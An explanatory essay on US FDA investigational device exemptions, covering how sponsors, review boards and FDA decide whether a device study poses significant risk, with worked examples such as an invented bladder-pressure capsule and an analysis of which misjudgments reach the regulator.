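# Investigational Device Exemptions and Significant-Risk Determinations

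## What an investigational device exemption is and who decides the risk

An investigational device exemption (IDE) is permission under United States law to ship an unapproved medical device and use it on people in a clinical study. If a study poses "significant risk" to participants, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medical devices, must approve an application for the exemption. Other studies get the same permission without an application, provided that a research ethics committee approves the study and its sponsor, the company or person behind it, meets a short list of conditions. The sponsor also makes the first judgment about whether the study poses significant risk. Developers of AI systems make a comparable judgment when they decide for themselves that an unreleased model is safe to use inside the company, and there are more than four decades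 of experience with this kind of delegation under the device rules.

### Why a study needs an exemption

A medical device is, roughly, any article that is meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, and that does not work mainly by chemical action or by being metabolized. FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions About Medical Devices* (2006) gives examples ranging from elastic bandages to replacement heart valves. FDA sorts all devices into three classes. Class I devices, such as bandages and examination gloves, have the lowest potential for harm and are subject only to general controls, including registration, labeling and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps and powered wheelchairs, are also subject to special controls. For class III devices, such as heart valves and silicone breast implants, FDA generally lacks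 the information to conclude that controls alone would make them reasonably safe and effective.

Manufacturers bring devices to market by one of two main routes. The easier route is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the device law, in which FDA agrees that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. For premarket approval, the harder route, the manufacturer must show with valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

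The maker of a new class III device needs clinical data to get premarket approval, but without approval it may not lawfully send the device to hospitals to collect them. Kahan (1996), in *Revolution by Phases*, published in a device-industry magazine, called these data "absolutely essential" for approval. With an IDE, a device that would otherwise need premarket approval, or have to meet a performance standard, may "be shipped lawfully" for investigation under *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980), part 812 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

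The exemption frees the device from the approval requirement and from the law's provisions on misbranding, registration and listing, premarket notification, banned devices, restricted devices, color additives, and records and reports. It also frees the device from all but one part of the good manufacturing practice rules. In return, the people running the study accept separate duties. For example, they may not promote the device or represent it as safe or effective for the use under study.

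### Who takes part

The *sponsor*, usually the device's manufacturer, initiates the study but does not conduct it. The *investigator* is the individual, typically a clinician, who uses the device on subjects or directly supervises its use. A company that has its own employees run a study remains the sponsor, and the employees are investigators. A doctor who both starts and runs a study is a sponsor-investigator and has the obligations of both roles.

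The ethics committee is the *institutional review board* (IRB), a group that an institution formally designates to review research on human subjects. The Code of Federal Regulations lists device manufacturers as institutions, alongside hospitals and universities. When FDA was drafting the rule, one commenter asked it to leave manufacturers out of the definition, fearing that firms would have to set up in-house committees. FDA kept them in and replied, in its May 1978 draft rule *Procedures for Investigational Device Exemptions*, that a firm would need its own committee only when its own employees were the subjects.

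### The three kinds of study

A *significant-risk* (SR) study is one with a potential for serious risk to the health, safety or welfare of its subjects. A trial of an implantable pacemaker is the standard example. Both FDA and an IRB must approve an SR study before it can begin.

A *nonsignificant-risk* (NSR) study is any other device study that the IDE rules cover. On an archived page, FDA lists most daily-wear contact lenses, ultrasonic dental scalers and ordinary urinary (Foley) catheters as examples of NSR devices. An NSR study needs IRB approval and must meet the rule's "abbreviated requirements." FDA then treats it as having an approved IDE, though in most cases the agency does not know the study exists.

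An *exempt* study belongs to one of a few listed categories to which almost none of part 812 applies. For example, a study of a new blood test is exempt if the test is properly labeled, the laboratory uses samples left over from routine care, and doctors confirm every diagnosis with an established test. A study of which of two grips customers prefer is also exempt, provided it puts nobody at risk and does not set out to measure safety or effectiveness. According to Kahan, FDA reads this last category very narrowly, and the IDE rules apply if there is even a hint that the study is about safety or effectiveness.

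An investigational device exemption (IDE) is an exemption from the rules for marketed devices. A nonsignificant-risk (NSR) study has an IDE even though nobody applied for it. An "exempt" study, however, is exempt from the IDE rules themselves, so it neither has nor needs an IDE.

### Device class and minimal risk are different scales

A study of a device in any class can be SR or NSR. In the 1970s, several commenters argued that class I and II devices are inherently low-risk and should be exempt from the IDE rules. FDA refused, reasoning that a study can use a device of any class in a way that endangers subjects, while a class III device may present little or no risk in a well-designed study with limited goals. The agency gave the most weight to the possible consequence for the subject. Its 2006 guidance likewise tells IRBs to consider the proposed use of the device and the procedures and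 tests in the protocol, not just the device itself.

"Minimal risk" is a separate, much lower threshold. It comes from the general rules for review boards, in FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Standards for Institutional Review Boards for Clinical Investigations* (1981), and means roughly the harm and discomfort that people encounter in daily life or in a routine examination. It mainly helps decide which studies can have expedited review, in which one or a few members act for the whole board. FDA's (1981) list of research that could qualify included voice recordings, moderate exercise by healthy volunteers, and the collection of dental plaque.

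Many NSR studies pose more than minimal risk but less than significant risk. For example, inserting an experimental catheter into someone's bladder causes more than everyday discomfort, but the study may well still be NSR. A board's finding that a study poses more than minimal risk therefore does not mean that FDA must approve it. An NSR finding also does not make the study eligible for expedited review.

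### How sponsors came to judge first

Congress created the exemption in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. *Federal Policies and the Medical Devices Industry* (1984), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, traces the law to alarm in the early 1970s over fraudulent and hazardous devices. Section 520(g) of the amended Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act called for regulations within 120 days to let qualified experts use unapproved devices in research.

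FDA's first proposal, in August 1976, set requirements mainly by device class. According to Public Citizen (1978), a consumer advocacy group, it would have required anyone testing a class III device on people to file a full application. The proposal drew 190 comments from industry, academics and private practitioners, and none from groups representing patients or consumers. Many commenters feared that the rule would stifle new devices.

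The draft of May 1978 replaced class with two other questions. Was the device "vital", meaning that it supported life, was a surgical implant, provided diagnostic data vital to a patient's care, or could cause permanent injury if it failed? And did the study pose "substantial" or "low" risk? The sponsor would answer both first. The final rule, which FDA published on January 18, 1980, folded the two questions into the single test of significant risk. The old and new categories do not match exactly, but the nearest equivalents are these:

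| Device and study | What the 1978 draft required | Nearest equivalent since 1980 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vital device, substantial risk | Full application to FDA | Full application to FDA |
| Vital device, low risk | Notice to FDA, then a 30-day wait | No filing before the study starts |
| Nonvital device, substantial risk | Notice to FDA, then a 30-day wait | Full application to FDA |
| Nonvital device, low risk | Notice to FDA, no wait | No filing before the study starts |

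FDA explained this design in the 1978 preamble. Grading studies by risk was "a means to avoid overregulation", and it directed attention to the research subject instead of the device's legal category. FDA also agreed with commenters that requiring a full submission for every study, whatever its risk, was unreasonable. It did not expect sponsors always to judge correctly, but it expected the review committee or the agency to correct their errors, because the notice or application would contain enough information to catch them.

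That argument depends heavily on the notice. Under the 1978 draft, FDA would have received a document on every study the rule covered and could have overruled a sponsor who had called a dangerous study low-risk. The 1980 rule was stricter than the draft for risky studies of nonvital devices, but it dropped the notice for all lower-tier studies. The published reasons therefore support a more cautious arrangement than the one FDA adopted. Without the notice, the IRB is the routine check on a sponsor's NSR judgment.

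The rule's opening sentence states a broader purpose, which is to encourage useful devices, so far as safety and ethics allow, and to that end "to maintain optimum freedom for scientific investigators". Congress wrote that phrase in section 520(g). A commenter on the August 1976 proposal had asked FDA to add this aim, but the agency declined in the May 1978 preamble, saying its other changes already struck the right balance. By September 1981, FDA (1981) was describing certain studies as not subject to its review "on the basis of the degree of risk to human subjects."

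In its 1978 proposal on IRBs, FDA gave several reasons to trust the boards: their knowledge of local conditions and of the investigators, their independence from competing interests, and their sensitivity to the community's ethical and scientific concerns. These are good reasons to ask a board whether a study is ethical and suits its site, but they have less to do with whether members know how a particular type of device has failed before. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that even medical professionals often lack the expertise to assess sophisticated devices, and gave this as a reason for federal device regulation.

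In December 1978, when the draft still included the notice, Public Citizen objected that FDA would be relying on the boards' risk assessments without the data to check them. The group accepted quicker review for experiments with minimal risk, but it wanted each board to submit its reasoning, evidence and any dissents. Its main example was an application from early that year by an importer of artificial lenses for the eye. The importer planned to sterilize the lenses in sodium hydroxide, a method involved in earlier outbreaks of contamination, after which surgeons had removed at least five patients' eyes. The boards apparently knew nothing of this. FDA's device bureau rejected the application, and the boards then approved a second protocol that was also unacceptable.

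This is a single case, told by an advocate, in which FDA knew the history of the earlier outbreaks and the boards did not. That history would matter just as much to a board deciding whether a study needs FDA review at all. But FDA was already reviewing these lenses, so the case does not show a board misjudging whether a study posed significant risk.

The boards' present role dates from January 27, 1981, when FDA issued general standards for IRBs and amended part 812 to fit them. The amendments, in FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1981), gave boards authority to approve, modify or disapprove every study under the part. They also added section 812.66, which covers what happens when a board decides that a supposedly NSR study involves a significant-risk device. Some commenters wanted FDA to require institutions to file formal assurances about their review arrangements,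 as its parent department did. FDA decided that the benefit did not justify the paperwork and chose to rely on publishing the rules, education, and inspections of IRBs.

According to Kahan, FDA issued guidance in June 1986 with examples of SR and NSR devices to help sponsors make the first judgment. The current version is FDA's *Significant Risk and Nonsignificant Risk Medical Device Studies* (2006). Kahan thought most sponsors would find the decision fairly straightforward. He still advised them to show FDA the protocol of an NSR study before starting, because the agency might otherwise reject the study's design at the end and the company would have to repeat the work.

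### The chain of decision

The sponsor makes the first risk determination. If it judges a study to be SR, it applies to FDA, and the application counts as approved if FDA does not respond within 30 days, according to FDA's *IDE Approval Process*. If it judges the study to be NSR, it briefly explains why to the IRB, which agrees or disagrees. If the board agrees, it can review the study itself, and once it approves the study, the sponsor can begin without notifying FDA. If the board disagrees, it must tell the investigator and, where appropriate, the sponsor, and the study cannot start without FDA's approval. Either the sponsor or the board can ask FDA for a written determination, which is final. If FDA has already made one, the board does not need to make its own. If FDA learns of a study on which no one has requested a determination, it can also notify the sponsor that an application is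 required.

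## The legal test for significant risk, applied to examples

The sponsor's first judgment turns on a definition in section 812.3(m) of the Code of Federal Regulations. A device under study is a "significant risk device" if it fits any one of four descriptions, or limbs:

1. The sponsor intends it as an implant, and it presents "a potential for serious risk" to a subject's health, safety or welfare.
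2. The sponsor presents it as supporting or sustaining human life, and it has the same potential.
3. It has a use of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease, or in protecting health in some other way, and it has the same potential.
4. It "otherwise presents" that potential.

For this purpose, an implant is a device placed in a surgical or natural cavity of the body and intended to stay there for at least 30 days. FDA may also treat devices placed for shorter periods as implants to protect public health.

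### Four limbs, one condition

The phrase about serious risk appears in every limb. Write S for "the device presents a potential for serious risk", and I, L and D for the three features: implant, life support, and substantial importance in diagnosis or treatment. The definition then reads:

SR = (I and S) or (L and S) or (D and S) or S = S

The first three parts of the test each require a potential for serious risk (S), so any device that meets one of them also meets S alone. The word "otherwise" in the last part does not change which devices the test covers. On a strict reading, it limits that part to devices that have the potential for serious risk but none of the three features. The first three parts cover the devices that have this potential and at least one feature, so the four parts together still cover exactly the devices for which S is true.

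An implant can therefore be NSR, and a device with none of the three features can be SR. People filling in a form can easily miss this. UCLA's *IDE Decision Worksheet* (2015) presents the parts of the test as separate yes-or-no questions, and a yes to any of them makes the study SR. This follows the rule, but a hurried reader may notice the first half of a question (is it an implant?) and skip the half about serious risk. Another may answer no to the questions about implants, life support and medical importance, and then treat the last question as a formality, although its answer now decides whether the study is SR.

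The three features no longer affect whether a device is significant-risk, because the present definition attaches the same risk condition to each and then adds a fourth category with that condition alone. Lawyers usually assume that every clause in a rule has an effect, but these features are probably left over from FDA's draft of May 1978. That draft used much the same features to define a "vital" device, and whether a device was vital helped determine what the sponsor had to file.

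These categories still help a reviewer identify risks. If an implant goes wrong, a surgeon may have to operate to remove it. When a life-support device fails, the failure itself injures the patient. A diagnostic device may do no physical harm but still lead a doctor to the wrong treatment, which is why FDA counted some diagnostic devices as vital in 1978.

### "Serious" has no definition and "potential" has no threshold

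The test depends on the phrase "potential for serious risk." Section 812.3 defines 20 terms but not "serious," and it sets no probability above which a possible harm counts. FDA's 2006 guidance on significant risk supplies neither a definition nor a threshold. It addresses the nature of the harm a reviewer should consider by repeating the phrase and referring the reader back to the definition of significant risk.

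The 1978 draft was much more concrete. It defined a "substantial risk" as one that may cause death, disfigurement, permanent injury or trouble in keeping a job. A risk also qualified if it could lead to an operation, a longer hospital stay than the patient's condition would normally need, a return to hospital, or increased invalidism. The least serious harm that qualified was moderate discomfort combined with a need for extensive outpatient care. Public Citizen attacked much of the draft but approved of this definition. It urged FDA to keep "moderate personal discomfort" despite objections from industry, and to delete "extensive" because it thought sponsors could exploit the word to classify hazardous experiments too low.

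Without an official definition, institutions write their own. *Significant vs. Non-Significant Risk Devices*, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), counts a harm as serious if it could threaten life, permanently impair a body function or permanently damage a body structure, or if it would need medical or surgical treatment to prevent such permanent damage. This standard is sensible, but it differs from the 1978 draft. If a device might cause an infection that keeps a patient in hospital for four extra days and then heals completely, the 1978 draft treated that as a substantial risk. Under UCSF's wording, the answer depends on whether the infection would have done permanent damage if left untreated, although UCSF does not say that its list of serious harms is complete. Two boards could therefore reach opposite answers about the same infection without either clearly contradicting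 the text of the rule.

At the time, the National Institutes of Health asked FDA to include the likelihood of harm in the definition of risk. FDA declined because many studies lack the data to judge it. FDA accepted that, where data exist, a reviewer could consider whether a harm is certain, frequent, infrequent or rare. It also tied both of its risk categories to the "likely foreseeable" consequences of a study, which would have ruled out far-fetched ones.

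The present definition has no such qualifier, and its wording, if anything, suggests the opposite. A risk is already a possibility of harm, so "a potential for serious risk" literally means the possibility of a possibility of serious harm. On that reading hardly any study would be NSR, because almost any object that touches a patient could conceivably injure someone badly. FDA plainly does not read it that way. It lists cotton and rayon tampons as NSR, even though tampons can in rare cases lead to toxic shock syndrome, which can kill. FDA must therefore be applying some cutoff for remote harms, but it has not said where that cutoff lies, so each sponsor and board has to guess.

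### What the 2006 guidance adds

FDA's guidance is the closest thing to an official method. It is not binding, and the word "should" in it indicates a suggestion. But FDA makes the final decision on whether a study is SR, so a sponsor who ignores the examples risks having the agency overrule it. FDA (2006) announced the guidance in the Federal Register that February and put it into effect immediately, without first asking for public comment.

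FDA updated its 1986 guidance in 1994, according to Kahan, and its October 1995 information sheet already contained the current definition. The January 2006 version replaced one from September 1998, revising the examples and clarifying what boards must do. FDA still listed the 2006 version as final on its website in February 2026, so the lists of example devices had not changed in 20 years.

A reviewer should judge the proposed use of a device, not the device alone. If the study requires an extra procedure, such as surgery to insert the device, the reviewer should also count the harm that procedure could cause. The reviewer should base the risk determination on how serious the possible harm is, and weigh risks against benefits separately, when deciding whether to approve the study.

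The same contact lens could be SR or NSR, depending on whether the study protocol includes sleeping in it. FDA treats a study of daily-wear lenses as NSR and a study of extended-wear lenses as SR, because sleeping in a lens can cause injuries that doctors do not normally see with daily wear.

A device's likely benefit does not affect whether a study is SR, but ethics committees find benefit harder to put aside because they spend most of their time weighing it. A study of a promising heart valve is SR because the valve could kill someone if it fails, even if the board concludes that the likely benefit far outweighs the danger. That benefit is a reason for FDA and the board to approve the study. FDA has separate guidance on this later step, in which it weighs risks against anticipated benefits and considers how far safeguards can offset uncertainty about an early device.

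### Absolute risk and added risk

The guidance's most instructive example is a marketed pacemaker that the manufacturer has modified, such as with new leads, a new battery pack or new software. FDA considers a study of the modified model SR even if that model may be safer than the one on sale, or only slightly riskier.

A study of a pacemaker with a new battery is a significant-risk study even if the battery is expected to make the device safer. The patient depends on an unapproved device to keep their heart beating and may die if it stops. That is the potential for serious risk in the definition, which doesn't mention any other device. Suppose the marketed model fails dangerously in 10 of every 10,000 patients a year, and the manufacturer expects the new battery to cut this to 8. A reviewer who counts only the difference, because the patient would have had a pacemaker anyway, will see a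 reduction in risk and call the study NSR, and FDA will never see it. Federal inspectors have found review boards making this mistake.

There is also a practical reason to ignore the difference. The figure of 8 is a forecast that the study is meant to test. If sponsors could avoid FDA review by predicting an improvement, they could do so most easily when nobody had yet tested the prediction.

UCSF tells its board to compare a pacemaker's risks and benefits with those of existing treatment only when deciding whether to approve the study. That seems right, because the board is then asking whether taking part is a reasonable choice for the patient, which depends heavily on the alternatives. The wording of part 812 may add to the confusion, because section 812.25(c) of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the sponsor's investigational plan to analyze "all increased risks" to subjects, even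 though the sponsor must disregard added risk in the risk determination.

FDA's third example seems at first to cut against the pacemaker example. It concerns a sensor pad that may be able to detect electrical activity in the spinal cord. The researchers try it out during an operation to repair the cord. FDA says the study may be NSR if four things are true:

- the patient would have had the operation anyway;
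- the pad itself presents no potential for serious risk, for instance because placing it would not prolong or interfere with the surgery;
- the surgeon does not implant the pad;
- the pad is not of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease.

The risks of spinal surgery do not count here because the patient would have faced them without the study. Why, then, does FDA count the risks of a pacemaker that the patient would also have needed without the study?

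The two examples are consistent if the reviewer considers the source of the harm. The spinal operation is ordinary care and its outcome does not depend on whether the pad works, while the pacemaker patient's survival depends on the new pacemaker. The reviewer should therefore count all the harm that could result from the device under study and from any procedure the study adds, but not the harm from care the patient would have received anyway. If a surgeon opened someone's back only to test the pad, the whole operation would count, and the study would be SR.

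Strictly, the last two conditions on the pad are unnecessary. Under the definition, a pad that presents no potential for serious risk is not an SR device, even if it is an implant or is important in diagnosis. FDA may have listed them out of caution, since an implanted pad would be much less likely to meet the condition about risk. But a reader could easily conclude that every implant is SR, when FDA's own lists include implants that are not.

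### Where the lists draw the line

The guidance ends with two long lists of commonly studied devices. Some of the neighbors across the line are surprising:

| Part of the body or function | Listed as NSR | Listed as SR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ear | Prostheses that replace the small bones of the ear | Cochlear implants |
| Blood vessels | Conventional implanted ports and long-term catheters | Stents and vena cava filters |
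| Bile ducts | General biliary catheters | Biliary stents |
| Bladder control | Electrical devices worn outside the body | Implanted electrical systems and injected bulking agents |
| Wounds | Most ordinary dressings | Tissue adhesives for several kinds of surgery |

The ear-bone prostheses and the vascular ports are implants, since they stay in the body for far longer than 30 days. FDA lists them as NSR, which confirms that being an implant does not make a device SR unless it also meets the risk condition. Tissue adhesives are SR in neurosurgery, eye surgery, heart procedures, and general and plastic surgery. A device can also be SR without touching the patient. FDA lists units for storing and transporting donor organs as SR, along with parts of the water-treatment systems used in kidney dialysis, and a fault in either could harm a patient indirectly.

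Many entries come with conditions because a device's risk depends on how it is used. General urological catheters, such as the Foley catheter, are NSR for use under 28 days, and a device that blocks the urethra to stop leakage is NSR for use under 14 days. Devices that treat pain by stimulating nerves through the skin are NSR, except when used for chest pain. Brain-wave monitors that measure the depth of anesthesia are NSR if the anesthetist does not use them to set the dose. FDA's conditions exclude uses in which a longer time in the body, a missed symptom or a wrong reading could do much more damage.

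Sponsors have to pay attention to qualifiers such as "conventional" in the NSR list. The list includes conventional ports and long-term catheters, dental fillings of traditional materials and designs, and eye drops for contact lens wearers, if the ingredients have been used in the eye before or are generally considered safe there. These qualifications are reasonable, but they make the list less helpful, because companies often study a device for what is new about it, and the newer it is, the less it resembles the entry on the list. The decision may well be as straightforward as Kahan expected for a new manufacturer's version of a familiar catheter, but it is much less clear for a port with an untried coating.

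FDA warns that a device's inclusion on the NSR list is not a final determination, because the reviewer must still consider how the study will use the device. The agency was more skeptical of lists in 1978, when a commenter asked for one of exempt products. FDA replied that products within a class differ too much for such a list to be feasible, and that a product with little risk in its approved use may be far more dangerous in a study. Those objections also apply to the present lists if anyone treats them as more than examples.

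### One invented device, step by step

Suppose a company has made a soft, battery-powered capsule, about the size of a bean, that records pressure inside the bladder. A nurse inserts it through the urethra, and a urologist removes it seven days later with an ordinary endoscope. The company wants to try it on 40 adults with incontinence and compare its readings with those of the established test, which is done in a clinic with a catheter.

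The company must first check whether the study is exempt. The capsule is new and the study is meant to measure how well it works, so the only plausible exemption is the one for diagnostic devices. That exemption requires noninvasive testing, and the Code of Federal Regulations treats a device that penetrates the urethra as invasive. The IDE rules therefore apply, and the company must make a risk determination.

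The company then goes through the features. The bladder is a natural cavity, but the capsule stays there for only seven days, well short of 30, so it is not an implant unless FDA decides to treat it as one. It does not support life. Doctors in the study will base treatment on the established test and ignore the capsule's readings, so the company can fairly argue that this use is not of substantial importance in diagnosis. The company cannot yet conclude that the device is NSR, because it has only learned that the first three limbs probably do not apply.

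The main task is to list what could go wrong, including in the procedures that the study adds. Inserting the capsule resembles inserting a Foley catheter, and removing it requires a conventional urological endoscope. FDA lists both instruments as NSR, which suggests that neither the procedures nor the ordinary risk of infection makes the study SR. This kind of comparison is legitimate because the company is using the listed devices to gauge how much total harm FDA will tolerate in an NSR study, not subtracting their risk from the capsule's.

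The capsule also poses two hazards that a simple catheter does not. It could drift into the bladder outlet and block it, and an untreated blockage could make urine back up and damage the kidneys. Its battery could also leak and burn the bladder wall. Either problem would be serious by UCSF's criteria, since doctors would have to intervene to prevent permanent damage.

Whether there is a "potential" for these injuries depends on the evidence. If the company has shown in the laboratory and in animals that the casing holds and that the capsule floats clear of the outlet, a board might consider both events too remote to count. Another board might disagree on the same tests, and the rule sets no numerical threshold to settle the matter. Without such tests, SR is the better answer. If the company has them and still has doubts, it can ask FDA.

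The capsule's claimed benefits do not affect whether the study is SR, though they could help the company win approval for it. The company may object that the capsule is more comfortable than the clinic test, causes fewer infections, and would spare some patients needless surgery by providing better measurements.

Small changes to the protocol or the device could change the answer. If the capsule stayed in for 60 days, it would be an implant, and mineral deposits would have time to build up on it. If surgeons decided whether to operate based on its readings, a false reading could lead to an unnecessary operation. The company could lower the risk by moving the battery outside the body and using a cord to hold the sensor away from the bladder outlet. This would remove the danger of a leak inside the bladder and most of the danger of a blockage. For a seven-day study of that version, the company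 could reasonably tell the board that the risk is nonsignificant.

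## What each decision triggers and what the regulator does not see

The maker of the bladder capsule now has to act on its decision. If the seven-day study is NSR, a nurse can insert the first capsule as soon as the board has approved the protocol and a patient consents. If it is SR, the company must first assemble a large file for FDA and wait up to 30 days for an answer. Sponsors, boards and FDA do not always follow the rules, but the rules determine who has to tell whom about what, and therefore how much FDA would learn even if everyone obeyed them.

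### Two routes to the first patient

In an SR application, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the sponsor to report all earlier clinical, animal and laboratory tests of the device, list every relevant publication, favorable or not, and attach copies of all other adverse information, including anything unpublished. The sponsor must also describe how it makes and stores the device in enough detail for a knowledgeable reader to judge the quality control. The application includes the study plan or a summary of it, the labels, the consent forms, and the names of the investigators and review boards. There is no preprinted form, according to FDA's *IDE Application*, but the sponsor must show reason to believe that the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge to be gained outweigh the risks.

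FDA can approve the study, approve it with modifications, or refuse it, for example because the sponsor left out material information or the study is scientifically unsound. After approval, the sponsor still needs FDA's agreement for most changes to the plan, but it can make some smaller changes and notify FDA within five working days.

In place of this application, the sponsor of an NSR study gives the board a "brief explanation" of its judgment. It must also label the device as investigational, ensure that investigators obtain informed consent, monitor the study and refrain from promoting the device. An SR sponsor has these duties too. The two routes differ mainly in how much the sponsor has to write down and who reads it:

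| | SR study | NSR study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before the start | FDA and IRB | IRB only |
| Evidence from earlier tests | Complete report to FDA, including adverse findings | No set report |
| Manufacturing | Detailed description to FDA | Statement in the sponsor's files on how far it will follow good manufacturing practice |
| Investigators | Signed agreements, and a current list to FDA every six months | Names in the sponsor's files |
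| Records each investigator must keep | Full case histories, device receipts, departures from the protocol | Proof of consent |
| Changes to the plan | FDA approval or notice, plus IRB review where appropriate | IRB review only |
| Yearly progress reports and final report | FDA and IRB | IRB only |

The difference in evidence from earlier tests matters most for the risk determination. A sponsor has to compile the adverse evidence about its device only after the study is judged SR, yet a board needs that evidence to make the judgment. The board can ask the sponsor about any aspect of the study, and the sponsor must answer accurately and completely. But the members have to know what to ask, and the boards in the 1978 eye-lens case apparently did not.

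Changes to a study create a similar problem. Suppose the board accepts the capsule study as NSR with the capsule left in for seven days, and the company later wants to leave it in for 60. FDA would have to approve so large a change in an SR study, but in an NSR study only the board can notice that the longer stay may have made the capsule a significant-risk device.

A study that plans to enroll emergency patients without their consent cannot take the easier route, whatever its risk. The researchers must apply to FDA and wait for its written authorization.

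An NSR finding can also bring a financial advantage. According to *Investigational Medical Devices* (2025), a Johns Hopkins Medicine guide for its researchers, NSR devices automatically fall into the category eligible for Medicare coverage. When a study has an FDA-approved IDE, FDA decides the category and may choose the one Medicare does not cover.

### What FDA hears about an NSR study

When a board agrees that a study is NSR, nobody has to tell FDA. Duke University School of Medicine's *IDE Sponsor and Investigator Training Modules* (2025) describe such studies as "approved and overseen solely by the IRB." That is slightly too strong, because the sponsor must still report some events to FDA:

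- its evaluation of any unanticipated adverse device effect, within 10 working days of first hearing of the effect;
- a board's withdrawal of its approval, within five working days;
- an investigator's use of the device without informed consent, within five working days of hearing about it;
- a request that investigators return, repair or dispose of devices, within 30 working days.

These are all signs of trouble. FDA may therefore first learn that an NSR study exists when something has gone wrong in it.

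An unanticipated adverse device effect is, roughly, a death or other serious harm associated with the device whose nature, severity or frequency the study plan did not identify. The investigator has 10 working days to tell the sponsor and the board, and the sponsor then has 10 more working days to report to FDA. FDA can therefore learn of the harm four weeks after the investigator does.

A sponsor does not have to report a serious harm to FDA as unanticipated if the plan predicted it and it occurs about as often and as severely as predicted. But the board is more likely to call a study SR if the plan predicts serious harm. A sponsor who wants an NSR finding therefore has a reason to leave such harms out of the plan, though it must then report them if they happen. The more a sponsor understates the danger, the more it will have to report, but this check works only after someone has been hurt,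 and only if the investigator connects the injury with the device. If the capsule blocks the bladder of a man who already has an enlarged prostate, his doctor may well think the prostate caused the blockage.

If the sponsor concludes that an unanticipated effect poses an unreasonable risk, it must stop the affected part of the study within five working days of that conclusion and within 15 working days of first learning of the effect. UCSF's *Complying with FDA Abbreviated Investigational Device Exemption (Abbreviated IDE) Requirements* (2025), a checklist for researchers, includes these deadlines. To restart an NSR study after such a stop, the sponsor needs approval from both the board and FDA, even though it began the study without FDA review.

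The sponsor must keep the reasons for its NSR judgment in its own files, in one place with the device's intended use, the study's objectives, and the names of the investigators and boards. It must retain this file for at least two years after the study ends, and FDA staff may inspect and copy it. An inspector can therefore check the sponsor's reasons against the definition of significant risk, but the sponsor does not have to tell FDA that the file exists.

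Under the Code of Federal Regulations, FDA does not disclose that an IDE exists until it approves the device for marketing, unless the IDE is already public knowledge. This protects sponsors' commercial plans, but it may also prevent a board from finding out whether FDA is treating a competitor's very similar device as SR. Anyone on whom a researcher has used an investigational device has the right to ask FDA for a copy of any report of adverse effects from that use.

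### Which mistakes come to light

When a board rejects a sponsor's NSR judgment, the sponsor must report the finding to FDA within five working days of learning of it. The IDE rules do not require the board to notify FDA itself, so the agency depends on the sponsor's report. The sponsor has to report only if the board makes a determination. If members express doubts and the sponsor withdraws the protocol before they decide, the rule's wording seems to require no report, and the sponsor could then try a board that it expects to be more lenient.

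If everyone follows the rules, these are the possible outcomes:

| Correct answer | Sponsor's judgment | Board's judgment | What reaches FDA before the study starts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SR | SR | Not needed | Full application |
| SR | NSR | SR | Report of the board's finding |
| SR | NSR | NSR | Nothing |
| NSR | SR | Not needed | Full application |
| NSR | NSR | SR | Report of the board's finding |
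| NSR | NSR | NSR | Nothing |

FDA learns of a study if either the sponsor or the review board judges it to be significant risk, even when that judgment is too cautious. If both wrongly judge a significant-risk study to be nonsignificant risk, FDA does not hear about it and cannot distinguish this case from one in which both are right.

The Johns Hopkins guide contains an error on the side of caution. It correctly defines an SR device as one that poses a potential for serious risk, but its list then includes any device that "is intended as an implant", without repeating the condition about risk. A researcher who relied on the list would apply to FDA for a study of an ear-bone prosthesis, which FDA lists as NSR. FDA would correct the mistake, because according to Johns Hopkins Medicine, FDA returns such applications and recommends that the researcher present the device to the IRB as NSR. If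 another hospital's guide left out the last part of the definition, which covers any other device with a potential for serious risk, researchers there would class some dangerous devices as NSR. They would not apply to FDA, so FDA would have no application to correct.

This also distorts what FDA can learn from experience. If sponsors and boards made equal numbers of cautious and lenient errors, FDA's files would contain nearly all the cautious ones and few of the lenient ones, and an official relying on the files would conclude that boards are too cautious. Boards also get lopsided feedback. A board that sends a harmless study to FDA will probably learn of its mistake, but one that approves a dangerous study without sending it to FDA may never find out, because a study can have a potential for serious harm and still finish without hurting anyone. Over the years this could make boards too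 lenient, although fear of a scandal presumably pushes them the other way.

FDA gets another chance to notice a lenient error if the sponsor submits the study's results in an application to market the device, but by then the subjects have already taken the risk. FDA doesn't get that chance if the company abandons the device, or if the sponsor is an academic who only wanted to publish a paper.

### Asking FDA first

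Sponsors, investigators and boards can ask FDA to decide whether a study is exempt, SR or NSR. FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025) gives the current procedure and calls this a Study Risk Determination request. The requester sends a cover letter and the study protocol, and FDA aims to reply within 90 days with a formal letter stating its decision. The sponsor can send copies of the letter to every board that reviews the study, but the boards must still decide whether to approve the study.

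A sponsor that is fairly sure its study is NSR must wait about three months to be certain, which discourages sponsors from asking FDA. The 90-day target is three times the 30 days FDA has to act on a full SR application, and a sponsor that takes its own NSR judgment straight to a board does not have to wait for FDA at all. FDA estimates that a submission under this program takes an average of 137 hours to prepare, but that figure covers many kinds of request, and a letter with a finished protocol attached should take much less.

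FDA also suggests that sponsors of NSR studies consider submitting the entire protocol for comment before they start, particularly if it raises unusual scientific or regulatory questions. It aims to respond within 70 days. Both procedures are voluntary, so FDA sees only the studies that someone chooses to show it, which are likely to be the ones someone had doubts about. A sponsor who is wrongly confident that its study is NSR has no reason to ask, and neither does a board that found the sponsor's explanation convincing.

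### Whether more boards would catch the error

Many studies take place at several hospitals, and each hospital may have its own board. One board's finding that the device is SR is enough to alert FDA, so having more boards should increase the chance of catching a mistaken finding that the device is not SR.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a sponsor has wrongly called a study NSR, and each of *n* boards has a probability of 0.3 of catching the mistake, independently of the others. Each board misses it with probability 0.7, and all of them miss it with probability 0.7^n. The chance that at least one board catches it is therefore

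P = 1 − 0.7^n

This is 30% for one board, 66% for three and 97% for ten, so on these figures ten boards that each perform rather poorly would together perform very well.

But the formula holds only if the boards make their mistakes independently, and they probably do not. All of them read the same sponsor's explanation, so if the capsule company does not mention that the battery could leak, all ten boards start without that information. They also consult the same FDA lists, and a board that hears that others have already accepted the study as NSR may review it less carefully.

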